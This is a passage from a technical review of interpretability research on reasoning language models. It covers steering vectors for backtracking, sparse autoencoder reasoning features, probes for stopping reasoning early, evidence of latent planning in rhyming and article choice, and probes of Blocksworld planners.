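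Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They collected 300 of its solutions and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then recorded the residual stream in layer 10 about 8 to 13 tokens before each mark, which is usually the start of the previous sentence. They computed the steering vector as the average activation at these positions minus the average at comparable positions in general, the same kind of difference that Hong and colleagues used for their reasoning direction.

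Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model wrote made it backtrack more. Vectors from other kinds of steps, such as deduction, had much less effect. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though not nearly as much.

When Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layer-10 vector, backtracking words such as "wait" did not score highly. Vectors from later layers did promote those words but were worse at steering. The layer-10 vector may represent something more abstract that leads to backtracking, such as doubt.

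However, the team measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and did not test whether the extra backtracking produced more right answers. Their controls also did not include the simplest alternative, inserting the word "Wait" into the model's text. More backtracking might not improve accuracy, since the survey by Hu and colleagues cites evidence that reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has. The survey also reports that steering works best once the model has finished setting out the problem, and that steering too hard can return the model to its original behaviour.

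### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Ward and colleagues also ran the same solutions through the original Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning training, and computed a second vector from its activations. This vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the first did, and the two vectors point in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.74). But neither vector made the original Llama backtrack. The original model seems to represent something that precedes backtracking, but only the reasoning model backtracks in response.

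The direction is only part of the mechanism, even in this one model. It is present in the activations much of the time, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it would be a poor detector of backtracking.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea in their title more directly by trying to turn base models into reasoning models through steering. They studied nine pairs, each with a base model and an existing reasoning model made from it.

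They used a very small sparse autoencoder (SAE) to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a steering vector for the base model for each kind. They ran both models over the reasoning model's solutions and found the tokens where their predictions differed. They adjusted the vectors until adding them made the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's word. They also trained a small extra network to set how strongly to steer.

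In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates every word while the reasoning model processes the same text. When both predict the same next word, the base model generates it without steering. When they disagree, the hybrid applies the SAE to the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step is due, then adds the matching vector to the base model. The hybrid's score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that it closes, a measure similar to the one used in activation patching.

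These are some of the accuracies on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
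| R1-Distill-8B | Imitating R1 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four ORZ models while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, which matches their table only if the average includes QwQ-32B. The four models trained purely by imitation average about 8%.

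The three 32B rows are the best evidence, because all three models share a base model and have similar gaps to close. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what imitation changes. The result for R1-Distill-8B fits well with Ward and colleagues' finding that steering could not make the base version of the same model backtrack.

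The controls are good. For ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

The experiments used the same prompt for the base and hybrid models and didn't test a better one, so the base models' scores may understate their ability. On GSM8K, the 32B base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7B base model's 71.5%, although a model more than four times the size should be better at school maths. Perhaps the 32B model often failed to finish properly or to state its answer clearly. If so, some of the recovery could come from fixing these problems, which a few worked examples in the prompt might also have fixed.

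All the models also had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The hybrid is an experiment to study what training does, and it has no use as a product because it runs the reasoning model at every step and usually scores lower than that model.

Hu and colleagues describe a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. With enough attempts at each problem, a base model solves as many problems as the version trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training only makes good solutions more likely. Other researchers have found that trained models produce solutions the base model never did. Results on artificial tasks offer one possible way to reconcile these findings. In those tasks, reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities if the model had already learned the basic skills and only had to combine them.

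### Reasoning features or favourite words?

With an SAE, researchers can look for reasoning features without first collecting examples of each behaviour. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from ten words, such as "wait" and "maybe", that R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions do. They then scored each SAE feature of R1-Distill-Llama-8B by how much of the total activation it accounts for near those words, compared with everywhere else:

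$$s_i=\frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j\mu_j(R)}-\frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j\mu_j(N)}$$

where $\mu_i(R)$ is the feature's average activation near the reasoning words and $\mu_i(N)$ its average elsewhere. (The full score also penalises features that respond to only one or two of the words.) They examined the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Then they amplified the most promising ones, one at a time. These are the results for four of the seven features they report, with accuracy based on the majority answer from four attempts:

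| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

Galichin and colleagues summarise this as a 13.4-point gain on AIME with 18.5% longer reasoning, but the two figures come from different features. Feature 61104 produced the 13.4-point gain and made the reasoning slightly shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four problems, and this was the best result among seven features. The team also used MATH-500 to choose which features to report, which makes the gains on that benchmark look better than they would on new problems.

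In one example, the model has to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, which normally takes it about 1,500 tokens. With a feature amplified, it used 2,000 tokens, wrote that it had covered all the bases, and gave the same answer.

An SAE feature that responds near the word "wait" may represent reconsidering, or just the word itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, which reported poor steering results, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, the study took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. That range includes weak responses, and in the main results 23% to 66% of the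 features responded strongly.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro examine 248 of the features that had passed. For each one, it tried to write text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature stayed almost inactive. It succeeded at both for every feature. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". One of the SAEs in this study came from Galichin and colleagues' work, though the researchers selected its features differently.

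A small calculation shows how an SAE can keep a recurring word and lose the reasoning around it. In an idealised version where the feature directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each coordinate $h_i$ to

$$z_i=\operatorname{sign}(h_i)\,\max\!\big(|h_i|-\lambda/2,\;0\big)$$

Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1.0 along one direction, while the reasoning has the same total strength but is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. With $\lambda=0.4$, the SAE keeps 0.8 of the word's contribution and sets about 95 of the reasoning's 100 coordinates to zero.

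The test is harsh, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind of failure. It would be useful to know whether features with a well-established meaning pass it. The study also doesn't rule out that a group of features together represents reasoning. But its results are a strong reason not to call something a reasoning feature just because it is active when a model reasons.

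### Steering compared with asking

A feature tied to vocabulary can still be useful for control. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose features that raise the scores of words typical of a strategy, then kept those that worked best on a small set of problems. They tested five strategies, including backtracking and checking an answer by another method, on Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Three language models judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. These are the average success rates, with the rates for backtracking in Qwen3-8B in the last column:

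| Method | AIME | GPQA | Backtracking, Qwen3-8B on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of the strategy's keywords | 41% | 49% | 39% |
| Inserting an instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% | 12% |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 62% | 72% | 55% |
| SAE feature | 76% | 87% | 78% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between steering and prompting, and steering worked clearly better. The models mostly ignored an instruction to backtrack, but they backtracked when steered. Raising the keywords' scores also worked much less well than steering with the SAE feature, so the feature's effect doesn't come only from making those words more likely.

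The steered features are in the last layer, like the multiplication feature that CRV found in Llama, so steering presumably just makes the model write something like "Alternatively" and then follow its own text. The judges also rated whether a strategy appeared, not whether it helped. Fang and colleagues report that redirecting faulty reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, but the significance of that gain depends on how much accuracy improves when the model simply tries again, since a second attempt corrects some wrong answers anyway.

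Developers who only want longer reasoning have other options as well, such as the weight edit in *ThinkEdit*.

### Stopping when the answer is ready

Dong and colleagues give an example of reasoning that goes on too long. Darrell and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. When the team interrupted it and asked for an answer, its answer was 99 (Allen's present age) at the start, 112 after 256 tokens, and 119 after 384. From 512 tokens on, it gave the correct answer, 109, and it spent the second half of its reasoning confirming this.

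Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to detect when a model has reached a right answer. They split each solution at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each part and label it right or wrong. The probe is a small network, often a linear classifier, that reads the model's last layer at the end of each part and estimates the probability $p_k$ that answer $k$ is right. The model stops at the first answer whose $p_k$ exceeds a threshold.

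On the MATH dataset, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.84, and its probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 0.85, it saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every solution after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at about the same number of tokens.

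So the model's activations contain information about whether its answer is right, but the model doesn't use it to stop. The same probe did worse on AIME problems, where its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average, and on logic puzzles, where its AUROC was 0.63.

More recent probes save more tokens in some settings. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe read the likely answer to multiple-choice questions from the model's activations. Stopping when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens with the same relative loss in performance. In one example, the probe was very confident from the first step, while the model wrote that it still needed to recall a term. Such savings are probably easiest on knowledge questions, because the activations may already contain the answer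 before the model starts to write.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe trained on MATH-500 to detect the point where the model settles on an answer. Stopping there saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA Diamond and 6% on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. Accuracy on ZebraLogic fell from 97% to 86%, a large loss for a 6% saving. Cutting every solution at the same percentage of its length did worse, reducing accuracy on MATH-500 from 80% to 57%. That rule is also impractical, because it requires knowing how long the full solution would have been.

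The classifier in *TERMINATOR* (2026) detects when the model's final answer first appears, whether or not that answer is right. This target is sensible because if the model is going to give a wrong answer anyway, generating another 5,000 tokens first has no benefit.

### Is a probe better than a token limit?

A developer can also stop reasoning early without reading any activations. One common method is to prompt the model for a trial answer at intervals and stop when the average probability it gives the answer's tokens is high enough. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) adds a condition on how much the model's attention has changed, because models can be overconfident on hard problems. In *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), the model instead judges whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. That paper cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly when they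 are wrong, and become more so as they reason for longer. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reading a model's internals gave better confidence estimates than asking it, but they didn't test using internals to decide when to stop.

The simplest rule of all is a fixed token limit, and Dong and colleagues made it the baseline. They set each rule to stop as early as possible while keeping its losses below 5%, with 95% confidence. A loss here is a question that the model gets right with full reasoning and wrong when stopped early. These are the tokens saved with Qwen3-8B:

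| Stopping rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| One signal from trial answers, such as confidence | 8.1% | 16.6% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Classifier combining several signals from trial answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |

The probe did better than the single signals, including the model's confidence in its trial answer. But it only matched the token limit on maths and did much worse on MMLU-Pro. The best rule on maths needs no access to activations. It uses a small classifier whose inputs are the confidence of the trial answers, whether they have stopped changing, and how often the model writes words like "wait".

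Token limits do well on MMLU-Pro largely because the model gets about a quarter of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping those solutions early loses no correct answers, and a limit stops all the long ones.

This is evidence against probes, but it isn't conclusive. Dong and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.69 on MATH-500. It read the activations after a fixed number of tokens, regardless of where that fell in a sentence, while Zhang and colleagues' probe read them just after the model had stated an answer. As with arithmetic errors, where the probe reads the activations probably matters a great deal. A fair test would put a probe at each stated answer and compare it with a token limit on the same questions.

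Any such rule also needs recalibrating for each kind of task. When Dong and colleagues transferred token limits and the trial-answer classifier from one benchmark to another, each exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases. With settings from GSM8K, both lost more than a fifth of the MATH-500 questions for Qwen3-8B. Recalibrating on the new task fixed this, but requires at least 59 questions with known answers.

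Training the model to reason less can save more tokens than any of these stopping rules. AdaptThink-7B is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with reinforcement learning to skip its reasoning on easy problems. On MATH-500, it used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original and was slightly more accurate (89.9% against 89.0%). The best stopping rule that Dong and colleagues tried on the original model was a token limit, which saved 24.9% and reduced accuracy to 86.8%. On MMLU-Pro, however, the token limit saved more than AdaptThink-7B (28.5% against 19.6%).

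## Do language models plan ahead, and does knowing it improve their plans?

A reasoning model often writes out a plan before it starts on a problem. A model may also plan without writing the plan down, by choosing a later word in advance and then choosing the words before it to fit. Researchers call this latent planning, and the best-known example is rhyming.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes before starting the line, rather than looking for one only at the end.

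The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the line tended to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same edit at other tokens had no effect. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

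The words in between changed too. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for making a comparison, presumably because "like a" is a convenient way to lead into "rabbit". This matters more than the change of ending because it suggests that the model used the ending to choose the words before it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have failed to capture a plan, or there may have been none. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public, so they have looked for the same behaviour in open models.

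### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Earlier studies often trained a probe to predict a word several tokens ahead and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe can succeed even when there is nothing to plan. Suppose a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe that reads the activations at 4 could easily predict that 10 will come three numbers later, but the model can write 6 without computing 10 first.

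They therefore require the representation of a later word to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is only forward planning, because the next word would be "is" for any capital.

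Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had proposed a similar test that a program can mostly carry out. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature with direction $d$ counts as a plan for a later token if it meets two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those whose scores $d$ raises most when one applies the logit lens to it.
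- **Precursor influence:** replacing the activation $h$ with $h-\alpha d$ at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

If the feature affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They exclude cases where the later token is already in the prompt or where the edit produces nonsense.

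When tested on the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. Features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to") combined at the last word to produce "habit", so the model seems to have improvised.

Researchers found that a language model planned ahead on some short Python problems. When asked to arrange digits into the largest possible number, the model began its code with "digits", and a feature for "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started with a different variable, never sorted anything, and failed the task. Of the 60 solved problems they analysed, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36.

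The test can also find a plan where there can't be one. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it traced the plan for the 2 in the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ back to the word "find" in the instructions. The feature at that word may affect the formula, but it can't be a plan for it, because the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers only after "find" and a transformer of this kind can't use later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen's definition is stricter here because it requires the intermediate words to suit the later one, not just to change.

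### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen started with a much shorter plan than a line of verse, the choice between "a" and "an". The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" leads to "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually got "a", the more common article, right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

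In that model's graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The researchers multiplied the features for the planned noun by five on the "an" prompts each model had got wrong. This made the correct article much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting random features did not help. On prompts that needed "a", the edit made almost no difference.

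The noun's features might raise the probability of "an" directly, since the two words often occur together. To check this, the team boosted those features again but froze all the others. The effect became much weaker and hurt as often as it helped, so most of the benefit must come through other features. Another of their tasks counts against the idea that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word. In that task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" before a number, and smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

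The mid-sized models seem to fail because they often don't activate the plan. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer of the noun's features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". This resembles the parentheses errors, where a component produced the right answer but the model gave it too little weight.

### Looking back for the rhyme

The Qwen3 models did less well at rhyming, which requires a longer plan. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggest that, near the end of the second line, features for an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its sound, a strategy that needs little foresight.

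Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with features for another one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each. If the model had written the new line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily there. It did about equally well with both lines.

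They did find some planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in simple stories sometimes made the model write a whole phrase leading to the word, and this happened more often in larger models. They suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from what it has already written, but their experiments did not test this.

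In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where the rhyme is stored in 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the upcoming rhyme clearly better than a probe at the next token. In ordinary text, a probe predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models seem to process couplets differently from ordinary text.

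They then used activation patching to see whether the models use this information. For example, they ran a couplet whose first line ended in "fright", but replaced the activations at one token with those from a line ending in "fear". This table shows how often the model then rhymed with the replacement, when they patched every layer at that token:

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
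|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The high numbers in the middle column are weak evidence of planning, since patching every layer at "fright" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The last column is better evidence, and it shows that only Gemma 3 27B relies on a copy of the rhyme at the line break, although probes could also detect the rhyme there in other models.

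In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the word to the line break around layer 30. Patching the line break at the single best layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, and patching only the path through five attention heads produced it 57% of the time. Patching through randomly chosen heads had no effect. The patching used only five pairs of prompts, but Ma and Rui found the same pattern by steering with much more data. They measured only the final rhyme, so they did not test whether the words before it adapted.

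### Is latent planning universal?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude that language models do plan ahead, at least those with a billion parameters or more. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they computed a difference-of-averages steering vector and added 1.5 times that vector at a single token. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's result.

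To test the words in between, the researchers remove the first line. Suppose the model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They delete "trick", show the model only the rest of that line, and ask it to finish. All 23 models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

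Maar and colleagues find backward planning in Qwen3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen find hardly any. Their different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model can still look back at the first line and is being steered towards the new rhyme, so it may find a suitable word even if the second line has prepared badly for it. Maar and colleagues show the second line alone, which makes their test more sensitive to preparation but also to topic. Lines that rhyme with "-ight" are often about light and night, so the steering vector may encode those subjects as well as the sound, and a model that starts writing about a golden glow will often end on "light" without having planned to.

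Maar and colleagues also steered 23 models at the end of a question towards one answer instead of another, such as "heart" instead of "eye". All 23 then wrote "a" more often and "an" less. But the nouns in each pair take different articles, so the steering vector may encode the choice of article itself. Hanna and Ameisen largely avoided this problem by boosting features for the noun.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. The word to rhyme with is already in the prompt, so a model can use ordinary attention to look back at it when producing the rhyme, without planning ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best example of planning because it represented a specific new word at the line break and then wrote a line leading to it. Gemma 3 27B also stores the rhyme at the line break, while most of the other open models seem to look back for it when producing the rhyme. Size helps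 within a model family but can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no effect at the line break and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B showed one.

### How far ahead, and how many routes?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's activations carry information. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed all the activations from the prompt into a single code, $A$. They also made a code $B$ from the last layer's activation at each later token, then calculated the mutual information

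$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often the two codes occur together. It is zero if knowing one code reveals nothing about the other.

In an artificial grammar, where the next word depends mostly on the last few, the information fell to about a fifth over ten tokens. It lasted much longer in a path-finding task, where the prompt listed the connections of a small network in random order and the model had to name the points on a route from start to goal. When the route had two points between the start and the goal, the model's activations on the prompt carried more information about the second point than about the first. The model may have worked backwards from the goal.

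Each route-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. When the model solved a problem with short routes, its activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it did not take as about the decoy. With longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 on the longer problems and solved 85% of them, while a model with ordinary training solved 60%.

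The counting example is a problem for this study too, because mutual information can't show what the model uses. But if models keep an unused route available, a developer might be able to switch a model to it when the first one fails. A good next step would be to activate the unused route and check whether the model follows it.

### Planning with blocks

A rhyme is a very limited kind of plan, because nearly any sensible line will do if it ends on the right sound. Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, is stricter. Blocks stand on a table, and an arm moves one at a time to build a given stack. Suppose that block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan is:

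1. Unstack C from A and put it on the table.
2. Pick up B and stack it on C.
3. Pick up A and stack it on B.

That is six actions, since lifting and placing count separately. Picking up A first would be invalid because C is on top of it. Picking up B first and stacking it on C is valid and achieves half of the goal, but it leaves A under two blocks, so the model would then have to undo its work.

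More formally, a state $s$ is the set of statements that are currently true, such as "C is on A" or "the arm is empty". An action $a$ is valid if $s$ contains all its preconditions, $\text{Pre}(a)\subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

$$s'=\big(s\setminus\text{Del}(a)\big)\cup\text{Add}(a)$$

where $\text{Del}(a)$ and $\text{Add}(a)$ are the statements it makes false and true. A plan works if every action is valid and the last state contains the goal. A short program can check this exactly.

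*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of planning inside language models, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B on such problems. The models filled in the missing colour at each step and completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans. The researchers then trained probes on only the successful plans to predict later steps. At the first step, a probe for Llama 2 predicted the sixth step with 51% accuracy.

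But the prompt contains the goal, which often reveals where the last block will go, so the probe may have detected the goal rather than a plan. The researchers also blocked the model's attention to all the earlier steps and then restored it for one. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They interpret this as causal evidence that the model looks ahead, but the second step may have helped only by providing information about where the blocks were.

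### Does a trained planner know which moves are possible?

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, asked whether a model that plans well also represents the state of the world. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on Blocksworld and on a task of delivering packages by aeroplane. They trained some models on optimal plans and others on random walks, which are sequences of randomly chosen valid actions whose final state is treated as the goal.

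To test what the models represent, researchers stopped a plan partway through and appended every possible next action in turn, valid or not. A linear probe on the middle and later layers separated valid actions from invalid ones with an F1 near 1.0. Probes for individual facts were less reliable. They always detected whether the arm was empty, but often not which block was on which. This is odd, because judging whether "unstack A from B" is valid requires knowing that A is on B. The information may be present in some other form, or the probe may have had too few examples of blocks on top of each other.

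They also checked whether the model's own probabilities ranked every valid action above every invalid one, and then tried problems with more blocks than the models had seen in training. These are the Blocksworld averages over three training runs:

| Training plans | Reached goal, 3–5 blocks | Ranked all valid actions higher | Only valid actions, 6 blocks | Reached goal, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
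| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 64% | 59% |

The model trained on optimal plans rarely ranked the actions correctly, although its activations separated them well. It had learned to give nearly all its probability to one good action and almost none to the others, valid or not. A low probability is therefore a poor sign that an action is impossible, and here the probe provides information that the output does not.

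The six-block results show the limits of that information. Of the plans written by the model trained on ordinary random walks, 72% contained only valid actions, but none reached the goal. A perfect detector of invalid actions would not have flagged that 72%. The models trained on optimal plans did best on average, though their results varied widely between runs. With ten blocks, they reached the goal only 6% of the time.

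The validity probe still worked well on these larger problems, but Emami and colleagues tested it only on plans in which all the model's own actions were valid, and they added the invalid actions themselves. A model's real mistakes may be harder to detect, since a model that wrongly represents a block as free could also represent the mistaken move as valid. The researchers also say they did not test whether the model uses its representation of validity to choose its actions.

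### Better plans, or at least a warning?

So far, this research has done little to raise the rate of valid plans. The closest it has come to repairing a plan is a single case from Nainani and colleagues, in which the base version of Gemma-2-2B, without instruction training, gave a wrong formula for tetrahedral numbers. The model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They knew which plan was wrong because they knew the answer, and they don't report how often the same approach works on other problems.

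Boosting features for "accountant" improved many more outputs, but it only corrected the choice between "a" and "an", and the researchers had to know the planned noun. Neither experiment gives developers a rule for choosing which plan to strengthen when they don't know the right answer.

An attempt to redirect a model's plan in a navigation task failed in all 456 runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes patching activations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid. The patches came from runs in which the researchers had moved either the model's position or the goal, so they should have changed the model's move, but they never did. Each patch covered only one layer, and the model may have read the original position from elsewhere. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did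 so all 144 times, but a patch with no effect would produce the same result.

Game-playing networks provide somewhat better evidence that plans exist. Nainani and colleagues cite studies that found representations of moves up to three turns ahead (counting both players' turns) in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and representations of planned box movements in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. These are not language models, and finding a network's plan does not by itself improve it.

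Two recent methods did raise success rates in related settings. *RoboIRS* (2026) steers the internal representations of a model that controls a robot. Average success on 15 simulated tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, with gains on 12 of them. The team chose tasks that the robot sometimes completed and sometimes failed. These left room for improvement, so the average gain is probably larger than it would be on tasks in general.

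In *LS-AR*, Gupta and Pignatelli (2026) built a small language model with a separate channel for the goal. The channel carries a vector that adjusts every layer of the decoder and changes after each action. When the researchers forced the model to make one bad move in Blocksworld, it still reached the goal 89% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary model of the same size. A version with a fixed goal vector succeeded 66% of the time, so the benefit seems to come from updating the vector. After two bad moves, success fell to 7%, against 6% for the ordinary model, and neither model solved any problem with a sixth block. The method is a new architecture with its own training, and it doesn't depend on finding a plan inside an existing model.

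Interpretability looks more promising for detecting planning errors than for repairing them. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), probes judged with 66% accuracy whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid, while the models' own answers were right 50% of the time. The probes did best on a task called "prog", with 88% accuracy, and in 45% of cases there the probe was right and the model wrong. Accuracy was about 58% on some other questions. It was only 71% on questions about which states a plan can reach, which is unfortunate because knowing whether the goal was still reachable would have helped with the random-walk planner.

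Even an imperfect warning about invalid moves could be valuable in a long plan because errors accumulate. If a model chooses an invalid action 10% of the time, only about 35% of its ten-step plans will be free of invalid actions ($0.9^{10}$). If a detector caught nine in ten of these errors and the model replaced each one caught with a valid action, the figure would rise to about 90% ($0.99^{10}$). This calculation assumes no harmful false alarms and doesn't measure whether the plans reach their goals.

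In Blocksworld, though, a program called a validator can catch every invalid action without looking inside the model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) recommends using validators after testing four models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. The models failed most of the problems, usually because they ignored an action's preconditions. The most elaborate prompting strategies and agent designs cost up to 20 to 30 times as much but did not improve average success. Any method based on a model's internals has to compete with a validator that costs almost nothing to run.

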